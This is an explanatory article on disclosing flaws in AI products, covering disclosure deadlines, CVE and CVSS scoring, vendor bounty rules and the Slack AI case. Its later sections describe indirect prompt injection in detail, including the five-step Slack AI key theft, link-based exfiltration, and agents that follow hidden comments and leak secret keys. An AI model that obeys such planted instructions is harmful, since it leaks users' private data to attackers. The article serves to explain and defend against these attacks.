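# Disclosing Vulnerabilities in AI Systems, and Counting Demonstrations Apart from Harm

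## Vulnerabilities, demonstrations and incidents

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a product's maker (the vendor), and eventually the public, about a security flaw in the product. The practice developed around ordinary software, and researchers now apply it to AI products too. Someone who finds a flaw in a chatbot or an office assistant usually reports it privately to the vendor, waits for a fix or a refusal, and then publishes a description of the attack. The researcher has normally run the attack on their own accounts, so nobody has been harmed. Public counts of AI incidents nevertheless sometimes list these reports alongside events that harmed people or organisations, and people then cite the totals as evidence of the size or growth of AI risk. How well a total supports such claims depends on which events it includes. Vendors also respond to reports differently. The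 maker of Slack AI, an assistant in a workplace chat product, rejected a report in August 2024, while the finders of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, kept it private until Microsoft had fixed it in 2025.

### A hotel lock

Suppose a hotel's bedroom doors have a latch that anyone can slip with a bank card. The latch is a *vulnerability*, or flaw, meaning a weakness that someone could use to cause harm, whether or not anyone has. If a guest films herself slipping the latch of her own room from the corridor and takes the film to the manager, that is a *demonstration*, a proof that the attack works, carried out here on property she has a right to use. If a thief later slips the latch of someone else's room, that is *exploitation*, the use of a flaw against a real target without permission. Security people say that exploitation happens "in the wild", meaning outside research.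 If the occupant returns to find her laptop gone, there has been an *incident*, an event in which an identifiable party was harmed or nearly harmed, or in which someone alleges that this happened.

Near harm means that a chain of events leading to harm was already under way and something outside the lock stopped it. An example is a thief who has the door open and a hand on the laptop when a porter happens to come round the corner. The guest's film does not count as near harm, because no theft was in progress. She has found a potential harm that nobody has yet seen occur. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes definitions for AI policy, calls this a "hazard", and the term in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, is "issue".

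Vulnerabilities, demonstrations and incidents do not have to follow one another in sequence. An attacker can exploit a vulnerability without anyone finding out, and an incident can happen without an attacker, as when a door fails to close and a toddler wanders into a stairwell. A demonstration is excellent evidence that a vulnerability exists, but very poor evidence about whether attackers have used it. An incident shows that something has certainly gone wrong, but not necessarily that a vulnerability was exploited, since a missing laptop may have been taken by a cleaner who had a key.

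### From secrecy to deadlines

Software researchers argued for years over what to do after finding a flaw. At first, they usually told the vendor and kept quiet. CERT, a clearinghouse for flaw reports, opened in 1988. Schneier (2001) describes in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, how it checked reports, alerted vendors and published only once a fix existed. Vendors therefore had no reason to hurry. Some threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws stayed open for years.

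Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, broke with earlier practice. Its contributors practised "full disclosure", publishing the details of a flaw to everyone, sometimes with a working *exploit*, the code that carries out the attack. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, made the central argument for it. The honest person who reports a flaw may not be the first to have found it, and attackers sometimes hold an exploit for months or years before the vendor learns of the flaw. Secrecy then keeps the details from everyone except the people who would misuse them. Rauch also noted that full disclosure did not rule out telling the vendor first, and that Bugtraq encouraged its posters to do so.

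The case against publishing details of flaws came from people who had to deal with the resulting attacks. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* quotes Marcus Ranum, founder of an intrusion-detection software company, complaining in 2000 of "armies and armies of script kiddies", people who run attack tools that they could not have written. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) offered better evidence. Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, examined five recent worms (programs that spread themselves between machines). All five used flaws for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code, including its file names. He argued that administrators need the patch but not instructions for exploiting the flaw. Schneier replied the next month that vendors dismiss a flaw as "theoretical" until someone publishes the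 details, and that only working code lets outsiders check that a patch works.

Culp showed that worm writers copied what researchers had published, but not how much damage silence would have prevented. His own account complicates his argument, because vendors had released the patches well before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and users had not installed them. Rauch's counterexample was a flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server that left millions of machines vulnerable yet led to relatively few attacks after publication. He also conceded that it is very hard to know what attackers are using, which weakens his example and everyone else's.

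Schneier described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes an easy-to-use tool for exploiting it, and falls, though never to zero, once a patch comes out. He called the area under the curve the window of exposure, and both sides of the disclosure dispute wanted to shrink it. Supporters of secrecy wanted to keep the danger low while the vendor worked on a patch, whereas supporters of publication accepted more danger in the meantime to make the vendor work faster. The eventual compromise, a private report with a fixed deadline, partly limits the danger while putting some pressure on the vendor.

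The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had adopted such a deadline a year before Culp wrote. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October 2000 the centre would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the same deadline. The centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard that many products share. It considers 45 days difficult for a large organisation to meet and sees no benefit in a shorter deadline.

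Vendors, meanwhile, had been calling their preferred approach "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) dropped the word "responsible". Under this approach, the finder and vendor try to agree a timeframe and ideally publish when the update comes out. If attacks begin first, they may publish early, with advice on how users can protect themselves. Microsoft chose attacks in the wild as the trigger because, in its view, many independent parties can observe them. That seems optimistic for data theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may not notice.

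The 90-day deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. Google (2015) called 90 days a middle-of-the-road figure, between CERT/CC's 45 and the 120 of ZDI, another disclosure programme, and added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch nearly ready. According to Project Zero (2019, since updated), its researchers had previously let vendors set the disclosure date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Under the deadlines, only 95 of 2,131 flaws (about 4.5%) had become public without a patch by 29 July 2025.

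That record is impressive, but it has no control group, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over other people's. Part of the gain may therefore have come at the expense of fixing flaws reported without a deadline. If a vendor decides not to fix something, Project Zero treats the report as an ordinary bug and publishes the details, reasoning that a vendor who sees no security problem has no grounds to ask for secrecy.

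In the broader sense, *coordinated disclosure* means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it later, on a timetable that both sides know, which can include a fixed deadline. The *embargo* is the period between the report and publication, when the finder and vendor keep the flaw secret. Project Zero uses "coordinated" more narrowly, only for arrangements in which the vendor chooses the publication date.

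An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers the vendor's side of disclosure. Its first edition appeared on 5 February 2014 (ISO, 2014), and a second replaced it in October 2018. The second edition was reviewed in 2024 and is listed as current (ISO, 2018). The standard contains requirements and recommendations for vendors, while the deadlines above are rules that finders set for themselves. StandICT.eu's *Vulnerability disclosure* gives the accompanying definition of a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions in a product that violates a security policy. Because this definition depends on what the product is supposed to do, a vendor can reject an accurate report by replying that the behaviour is intended. That reply is easy to give for AI products because their intended behaviour is often vague.

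Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a flaw patched on day 47 would be published on day 77. On 13 November 2026, the team abolished the extra 30 days. It now publishes on day 90, whether or not the flaw is fixed, and plans to move to day 60 on 2 February 2027 and day 30 on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models have made it more likely that someone else will find the same bug before publication, and that attackers can now use a patch to identify the flaw almost immediately.

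Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the disclosure window for flaws the company reports to others from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure windows* quotes a critic, the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to burn out and give up.

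### Identifiers and severity scores

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each recorded flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2016-7613, so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign the identifiers. CERT/CC prefers vendors to number the flaws in their own products, and steps in when no affected vendor has the authority or when one that has it declines. An identifier therefore shows that an authorised body accepted the flaw as worth recording, not that anyone has used it to break in. A real flaw may also lack an identifier, because the vendor who would assign one may dispute the report.

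ITPro reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. These are weaknesses rather than attacks, and researchers found many of them before any attacker did. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, hoped the industry had come to regard the mere existence of vulnerabilities as "neither surprising nor alarming".

The identifier often comes with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. In version 3.1, an analyst judges how easy the attack is (whether it works over a network, and whether it needs special conditions, an account or a click from the victim) and how much it would damage the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. Each answer has a fixed weight. For example, a flaw might let anyone on the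 internet read all the data but alter none of it, with no login and no click from the victim. The ease part of its score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9, and the damage part is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6. The total is 7.5, which counts as "high". If the victim has to click on something, the last 0.85 becomes 0.62, and the score drops to 6.5, or "medium".

The base score doesn't depend on whether anyone has used the flaw. The hotel's latch would get the same score on the day the locksmith fitted it as it would after a hundred burglaries. Version 4 of the system has an optional adjustment for reported attacks, but vendors' notices usually give the base score without it. A 9 means that exploitation would be easy or very damaging, and generally both.

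There is disagreement over whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects what happens to users after attackers find a flaw, but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero sets the same deadline regardless of severity. Anthropic varies its deadlines by severity. Both policies make an exception for flaws that attackers are already using, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic's deadline for those is seven days.

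### Instructions hidden in documents

The flaw behind most data-theft demonstrations on AI assistants is hard to remove because it comes from the way language models take in text. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals, receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a continuation. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any email or web page that the user wants summarised. *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, who describes all of this as getting "glued together". He concludes that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

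*Indirect prompt injection* takes advantage of this. An attacker hides instructions in content that the system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. A stranger might send an email whose last paragraph, in white type on a white background, tells any AI assistant to look up the reader's latest password reset and include it in the summary. The victim types nothing suspicious and may never open the email. ("Direct" injection is the simpler case, in which the person typing to the model tries to talk it out of its rules.)

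Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data through separate channels, so that a database doesn't run a customer's surname as a command just because it looks like one. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model not to follow instructions inside them, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. But the model still has to determine which text to treat as instructions, and a cleverly written passage may cause it to follow the attacker's.

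The attacker's paragraph often reaches the model through *retrieval*. When an employee asks an office assistant a question, the product searches the messages and documents that the employee may open and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input along with the question. The model then answers from all of this text. An attacker who can place a document where the search will find it can therefore add text to the model's input without ever seeing the conversation. The document only has to match a question that somebody is likely to ask. Because the search runs with the employee's permissions, the same input may also contain passages from files that the attacker could never have opened.

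An attacker who can make an assistant follow instructions cannot necessarily use it to steal data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together make theft possible: the system has access to private data, it reads content that an outsider can influence, and it can communicate with the outside world. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, without untrusted content the attacker cannot insert instructions by this route, and without outside communication the data cannot reach the attacker. However, each condition is also a reason to buy the product. Willison observes that access to private data is one of the most common purposes of giving a model tools.

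People most easily overlook the way out, because it need not look like sending anything. Security people use the term *exfiltration* for moving private data to a place the attacker controls, and an ordinary link is enough to do it. The attacker injects an instruction for the model to write a link to the attacker's website with the secret added to the end of the address. When the victim clicks, the browser requests that address, and the secret appears in the attacker's server log. A picture can be worse, since many programs fetch pictures automatically, without a click.

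## How a flaw in an AI system is reported and judged

Suppose a researcher, Dana, finds a leak like this in an office assistant. She emails hidden instructions to a second account of her own, asks the assistant to summarise that inbox, and sees a made-up password arrive in her server log, which demonstrates the leak. The vendor mostly controls what happens next. It decides whether her finding counts as a flaw, how serious it is, and what to pay her.

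### Sending the report

Dana may not find anywhere to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. About 40% ran a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays for valid reports, and 16% had a reporting policy without payment. The rest offered little more than an email address. Among companies that make the underlying models, only 8% lacked a channel.

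Many companies put the address for reporting flaws in a file called security.txt, at a standard location on their website. The file on Anthropic's site links to a form on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other firms. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* also directs people who find flaws to a bounty programme, while Microsoft takes reports through its own portal.

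Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, requires a report to include the flaw's type, severity, and location, the steps to reproduce it, and proof such as a script or screen recording. Anthropic also asks whether the finder plans to publish. Its newer bounty rules require a working proof of concept, and Anthropic may close theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI.

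Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* asks for a detail specific to chatbots, the conversation ID, which the researcher gets by typing "/id" into the chat. In early 2026, Microsoft ran a separate bounty, open only to participants in a hacking event, for its workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also asked those researchers to describe how they expected the system to behave, which someone reporting a crash in a spreadsheet program wouldn't normally have to explain.

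The vendors also want to recognise researchers. Microsoft asks them to put the string "MSOBB" in the name of their test account where possible, and Anthropic requires a HackerOne email address and a label on each request. Anthropic forbids attacks on other people's accounts and tells researchers to do no more than they need to prove the flaw exists. Dana's fake password in her own inbox is the sort of evidence these rules call for. A researcher who follows them will usually have no victim to show the vendor, even if the flaw is dangerous.

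### Getting the attack to work twice

The vendor's staff then try to repeat the attack. With ordinary software, the same input on the same version usually gives the same result. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so Dana's email might work on one attempt and fail on the next.

OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent (an assistant that can take actions), provided that the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold makes reports easier for the vendor to check. If an attack works half the time, a tester who tries it five times has only a 3% chance of seeing five failures. If it works one time in five, that chance is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the tester may honestly reply that the attack doesn't work.

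But an attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous. An email that succeeds 2% of the time, sent to 100 employees, has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. Email is cheap, and the attacker doesn't much care which employee's assistant is compromised. The threshold therefore excludes some attacks that would be worth an attacker's time. It is also hard to check with only a few trials, since an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding in at least six of ten trials. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of trials.

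Flaws are also harder to reproduce in cloud services, because the vendor can change the model, its standing instructions or the filters around it without the user noticing. Microsoft requires a flaw to be reproducible on the "latest, fully patched version" of the product, but a user of a hosted assistant can't install last month's version to compare. If Dana's attack stops working on Thursday, she can't easily tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw, changed something unrelated, or the attack failed by chance. The conversation ID helps by identifying the exchange in which the attack succeeded. A careful finder would also record the date and the number of attempts, including the failures.

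Researchers and companies sometimes disagree about whether a flaw can be reproduced. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan attacked AI agents that work on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. Guan hid instructions in an HTML comment, which an agent can read but people viewing the page can't see. When a developer assigned the task to GitHub's Copilot Agent, the agent followed the hidden instructions. GitHub first called this a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", but later paid Guan $500.

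### Security flaw or bad answer

Once the attack works, the vendor has to decide whether it is a security problem. A security flaw is, roughly, one that lets someone reach data or take actions they have no right to. In these policies, a *safety* problem is a model producing something it shouldn't, such as abuse or instructions for making a weapon. Vendors usually send the two to different teams, and often pay only for security flaws.

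A *jailbreak*, a prompt that makes a model break its rules, normally counts as a safety issue, because the user types it and the immediate result is text on their own screen. Indirect prompt injection looks much more like an ordinary security flaw, because the attacker and the victim are different people. The techniques can be similar, since both get the model to follow instructions it should have ignored.

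Microsoft rates the severity of a prompt injection by its consequences. As of November 2024, it rated an injection "Critical" if it could steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf without any interaction by the victim. If the victim had to click something, the rating fell to "Important". If the attacker could only influence the model's output, Microsoft called it a "content-related issue" and assessed it separately. Dana's hidden email could fall into any of these categories, depending on whether it leaks the password through a picture, leaks it through a link, or only makes the summary wrong.

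This ranking works reasonably well for most reports, but it handles some cases badly. For example, the hidden text might make the assistant tell an accountant that a supplier has changed its bank details. No data leaves the company and the assistant takes no action. The classification, read literally, makes this a content issue, although the accountant may then send the money to a thief.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* draw a related distinction between a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, and an "abuse risk", which is often inherent to a useful feature that needs safeguards against misuse rather than removal. An assistant that reads email from strangers fits both descriptions fairly well, because the attack depends on a feature that customers want.

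Piao and colleagues found that vendors often reply that the behaviour is by design. Seven vendors excluded some AI reports because the supposed attack was expected model behaviour, and eight because it had too little demonstrable impact. Slack gave a broadly similar reply in 2024. The argument is sometimes fair, for example when the user has chosen to let the system act without asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who switches the mode on responsible for this and does not consider it a flaw.

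A design decision that the user never noticed making is harder to assess. In Dana's case, the search retrieved a relevant email, the model followed text in its input, and the chat window displayed a picture. Each part did roughly what its programmers intended, and no line of code is wrong. Either of two changes might be called the fix: the vendor could block pictures from unknown sites, which would close this route, or train the model to resist such instructions, which would help but guarantee nothing.

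This affects who gets paid, because bounties generally go only to the first person to report a flaw. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If that cause is that models can't reliably separate instructions from data, almost every prompt injection could count as a duplicate of the first. Nobody seems to apply the rule that broadly, but Microsoft's usual exclusions include any category of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Anthropic warns that it will probably close some reports about Claude Code's permission prompts as duplicates while it works on a more general fix.

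The flaw may also be in another company's system. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model directly to OpenAI. Anthropic asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it to each company separately, so one technique can lead to several reports, verdicts and perhaps payments.

### The four policies compared

Despite their different wording, the four largest programmes mostly seek reports of attacks that affect another person, and mostly exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties.

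According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme that Google launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections. But TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists prompt injection among the vulnerabilities it covers. The reports probably differ because Google excludes injections that only change what the model writes. It accepts attacks that steal data or alter a victim's account, and attackers can use hidden instructions to do either.

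| | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and date | Copilot bounty, revised 7 April 2026 | AI reward programme, October 2025 | Safety bounty, 25 March 2026; CVE policy, 20 November 2025 | Public bounty, 7 May 2026; jailbreak programme, 16 March 2026 |
| Prompt injection | In scope if it affects the security of someone besides the attacker | In scope if it causes theft or unauthorised actions; out if it only affects content | In scope if it hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time | Not named |
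| Data theft through an assistant | In scope | In scope | In scope, with the same 50% rule | Not named; flaws in code and infrastructure are in scope |
| Jailbreaks | Not named; effects on the attacker alone usually earn nothing | Out of scope | Out of scope; occasional private campaigns | Out of the public bounty; separate programme for universal jailbreaks |
| Harmful output | Usually no bounty; separate reporting route | Out of scope | Out unless there is a demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Out of scope; reports by email |
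| Payment | $250 to $30,000 | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | No amounts in the announcement | Up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak; $100 for some documentation changes |
| What the finder keeps private | Details, normally until the update, under coordinated disclosure | Google says it pays for bugs, not for silence | Details until a fix or sufficient mitigation, then a joint timetable | Existence and details until written confirmation; in the jailbreak programme, even resolved jailbreaks |

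Anthropic's public rules are the hardest for Dana to interpret. They exclude "model content and responses", including jailbreaks and hallucinations (confident false statements by a model), but do not mention prompt injection. A leak through an injected instruction involves both a model's response and the code around it. Anthropic paid Guan for a report of this type in November 2025, which suggests that it will accept at least some of them, although that payment came before the current version of the rules.

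Anthropic's secrecy terms also differ between its two programmes. The public bounty lets a finder eventually publish, at a time agreed with the company. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sign a non-disclosure agreement, and need the company's permission to disclose even jailbreaks it has already dealt with. The programme looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions, and tests them with harmful questions about biology. There is an obvious reason to keep this material secret, but outsiders then can't count the successful jailbreaks or check how well the repairs worked.

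### What changed after 2024

These programmes are fairly new. In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) published a severity classification for AI flaws that left out some manipulations affecting only the attacker. That October, Google (2023) listed which AI attacks were in and out of scope, and excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible. For example, Google wouldn't pay for a report that a model had answered a dangerous question if the answer was already online. OpenAI's 2026 bounty similarly excludes information that people can easily find with a search engine.

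In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was then starting to test one, by invitation only, that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* later raised the maximum to $25,000, and the current programme pays up to $35,000. OpenAI also runs private campaigns on biological risks, and its public safety bounty now accepts some reports that wouldn't meet the usual criteria for a security flaw.

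Google had paid researchers more than $430,000 for AI-related reports before it launched a dedicated programme in 2025. The managers responsible conceded that the earlier scope "wasn't always clear". Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that a single panel now reviews the reports and pays the highest reward under either the abuse or the security rules, so in principle finders no longer lose money by guessing the wrong category.

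Most of the industry has moved more slowly. Piao and colleagues found that only 18% of the 264 companies they studied mentioned AI issues in their disclosure policies. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it, compared with 3 of 11 for jailbreaks and 1 of 7 for hallucinations. These counts are small and cover written rules rather than decisions on actual reports, but they fit the pattern in the four large programmes.

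### Severity and payment

If Dana's report is in scope, the payment depends largely on the flaw's severity. Microsoft sets its bounties by the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. For information disclosure, a critical flaw earns $12,000 with a high-quality report but only $4,000 with a low-quality one. A high-quality report of a flaw rated "Important", a lower severity, earns $6,000, which is more than a low-quality report of a critical flaw.

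Microsoft reserves its advertised maximum of $30,000 for flaws such as code injection, where an attacker gets the system to run a program. Its severity classification puts prompt injection under "inference manipulation", which pays at most $8,000 in the Copilot bounty. A report that also qualifies as information disclosure could earn $12,000, because Microsoft pays only the highest award for which a report is eligible.

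Google's highest reward is also for attacks that change a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays $20,000 for these and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data, before any bonuses. In the Piao study, 33 bounty programs had public reward information for AI flaws. Of these, 20 used the same scale as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary ones of similar severity, and four paid less.

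A flaw can be rated severe and still earn a small reward. Guan reported an attack on Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes. An instruction in the title of a proposed change made the tool post secret keys in a public comment. Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. It also added a warning to the tool's documentation. This may explain the amount, since Anthropic's current rules set a discretionary reward of $100 for reports that lead it to update documentation about security risks.

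### Who gets a CVE identifier

A bounty payment is usually private between the vendor and the finder, but a CVE identifier puts the flaw on the public record. Whether an AI flaw gets a CVE identifier therefore affects what outsiders can later count.

The CVE programme has no separate list for AI flaws. It does not exclude hosted services, and its record format has a tag for flaws that exist only in them. But the vendors who assign many of the identifiers can set their own narrow policies.

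OpenAI (2025) generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to "server-side issues", meaning flaws on its own computers. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other safety problems. A security flaw must also be exploitable and important to qualify. Under these rules, Dana's leak would probably not have received an identifier if she had found it in an assistant running entirely on OpenAI's servers, however serious it was.

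The practical argument for this rule is that customers use an identifier to learn what to update, and they have nothing to install if the vendor repairs its own server. But customers could also learn from an identifier that their data had been at risk, and roughly when, which they might want to know before deciding whether to look for a theft. Microsoft assigned an identifier to EchoLeak even though it fixed that flaw on its own servers.

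Guan's cases don't fit the hosted-service argument very well. The tools ran in customers' own automated workflows on GitHub, and some customers had locked them to particular versions, so those customers did have something to update. According to The Next Web, Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid Guan, but none of them assigned an identifier or published an advisory. Vulnerability scanners rely on such records, so they would not have flagged the older versions. Three flaws in another Anthropic product, a program that connects models to code repositories, do have identifiers, so the company has no blanket rule against them.

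CERT/CC can sometimes assign a CVE identifier when a vendor refuses to. Even so, the public CVE list is skewed towards flaws in software that customers install over those in services that vendors run, and the best-known AI assistants are largely services. A rise in AI-related CVE entries could come from new flaws or from a vendor deciding to publish more of them.

### Why vendors keep the scope narrow

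The vendors have decent reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google explains in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. It is also hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. For example, one researcher might ask the model to play a chemist in a novel and another might ask it to play a chemist in a film. A bounty that pays the first reporter needs a way to decide whether the second has found anything new. Google also warns in its policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

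Other vendors make similar points. OpenAI has said that it can't fix some issues directly. Amazon sees no clear security impact in some bad outputs, even when it can verify them, and GitHub accepts certain low risks to keep its product usable. Bounties work best for flaws that a vendor can confirm, pay for and fix, and a model's occasional awful output doesn't fit that process.

Researchers complain that vendors apply this reasoning even to flaws that are plainly security problems. An attacker who steals a GitHub key through a hidden instruction can do as much with it as one who steals it through a conventional bug. Vendors in the Piao study mostly agree when the policy describes the result. Of the mentions of flaws defined by a breach of system security, such as access to another customer's data, 91% put them in scope. Disagreement is more common when a policy names the technique. Dana would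 therefore do better to put "steals another user's email" at the top of her report and "prompt injection" further down.

The complaint about jailbreaks and harmful output is harder to settle. Piao and colleagues compared the vendors' policies with 320 AI incidents linked to those vendors, and found that most of the incidents concerned content safety, while the vendors mostly concentrated on technical flaws. This suggests a gap, but it doesn't show that bounties would close it, because many harmful outputs come from ordinary use with no attacker involved, and a vendor can learn about those from user complaints. The objection is stronger when a vendor excludes a problem from its bounty and provides no other way to report it. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all have a separate way to report at least some of what they exclude. Piao and colleagues classed 44% of vendors as silent on AI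 reports and another 39% as restrictive, meaning that they reject AI reports or have no disclosure channel.

### Legal exposure and safe harbours

Dana also takes a legal risk by testing the assistant. Computer misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibit unauthorised access to computers. Her account gives her permission to use the assistant, but perhaps not to attack it, and the vendor's terms of service may forbid what she did. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, warn that broad readings of such terms deter researchers. Many terms ban "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which a careful test can resemble.

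Breaking a company's terms isn't necessarily a crime, and a prosecution over a fake password in a test inbox seems unlikely. The more likely risk is that the vendor closes Dana's account or sends her a lawyer's letter. A researcher without an employer's legal department may decide a $500 bounty isn't worth that risk.

A *safe harbour* is a vendor's promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of disclosure policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that don't. The difference probably arises because companies with more developed policies are also more likely to mention AI.

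Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research and disclosure that follow its policy, but it alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith, and the promise doesn't mention account bans. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the vulnerabilities it covers. Prompt injection is arguably adversarial testing of a model, so Dana might reasonably wonder whether the promise applies to her. She could ask Anthropic before testing, as the company invites researchers to do.

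OpenAI addressed this problem more directly in the bounty rules in force in July 2024. It didn't pay for reports of problems with model behaviour, but its safe harbour covered research on them. Separating legal protection from payment seems sensible, because a vendor may have good reasons not to buy every jailbreak, but they don't justify threatening the person who found one.

Microsoft has a legal safe harbour for its bounty programmes and rules on how researchers may test. In one research challenge, Microsoft allowed participants to prove that a flaw gave them administrator access, but not to use that access to run system commands. It also prohibited any use of a service that broke the service's terms. If those terms are vague about testing, a rule like that can bring back the uncertainty that a safe harbour is meant to remove.

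Calls for explicit protection of AI research have had some effect since 2024. HackerOne's programme records now include a field for an AI safe harbour, separate from the general one. The field is blank in Anthropic's (2026) records from May, which may mean only that nobody filled it in. Cohen and Sherrets write that HackerOne also supported an exemption from copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research, and urged the US Justice Department to extend its existing protections for good-faith security research to AI research.

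Such changes would matter because a vendor can waive only its own right to sue. It can't promise that a prosecutor won't bring charges, or waive the claims of a customer whose data a researcher has copied. If Dana had tested her email on a stranger's inbox instead of her own, the vendor's safe harbour would not have protected her from a legal claim by the stranger.

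## Slack AI, August 2024: a report the vendor rejected

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor told Slack, the workplace chat company that Salesforce owns, about a leak much like Dana's. A business using Slack has a *workspace*, where its staff post messages in channels. Any member can search and read a public channel, but only people who belong to a private channel can read it. Slack AI, a paid add-on, answers members' questions by searching the messages.

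PromptArmor showed that someone could use a public channel to steal data from a private one. Slack replied that the product was working as intended. PromptArmor published the attack the next day, and Slack patched the vulnerability that same day.

### Stealing a key through an answer

The example secret in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* is an API key, a kind of password that one program uses to gain access to another. The attack has five steps:

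1. A user saves an API key in a private channel that has no other members.
2. The attacker, who can't read that channel, creates a public one and posts an instruction there. It tells the model to answer requests for the key with a fake error message and a link for logging in again, and to add the key to the link's address.
3. The user asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds the user's message and the attacker's, and both enter the model's input.
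4. The model follows the instruction. The user sees an error message with a link, which leads to the attacker's website and has the key in its address.
5. The user clicks, and the key appears in the attacker's server log.

The attacker doesn't know the key until the last step. The posted instruction contains only a placeholder, and the model replaces it with the real key.

The victim would have had trouble working out what happened. The attacker was the only member of the public channel, and other people would see it only if they searched for it. Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but here it cited only the private channel. A user who checked the citation would have found their own message containing the correct key. The attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results.

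PromptArmor also demonstrated a *phishing* attack, which tricks someone into giving information away. A user asked for a summary of their manager's messages, and the answer contained a login link chosen by the attacker. The link carried no private data, so the attacker would still have needed the user to type a password into a fake page. This time Slack AI cited the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations varied by chance.

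### What PromptArmor tested and what it inferred

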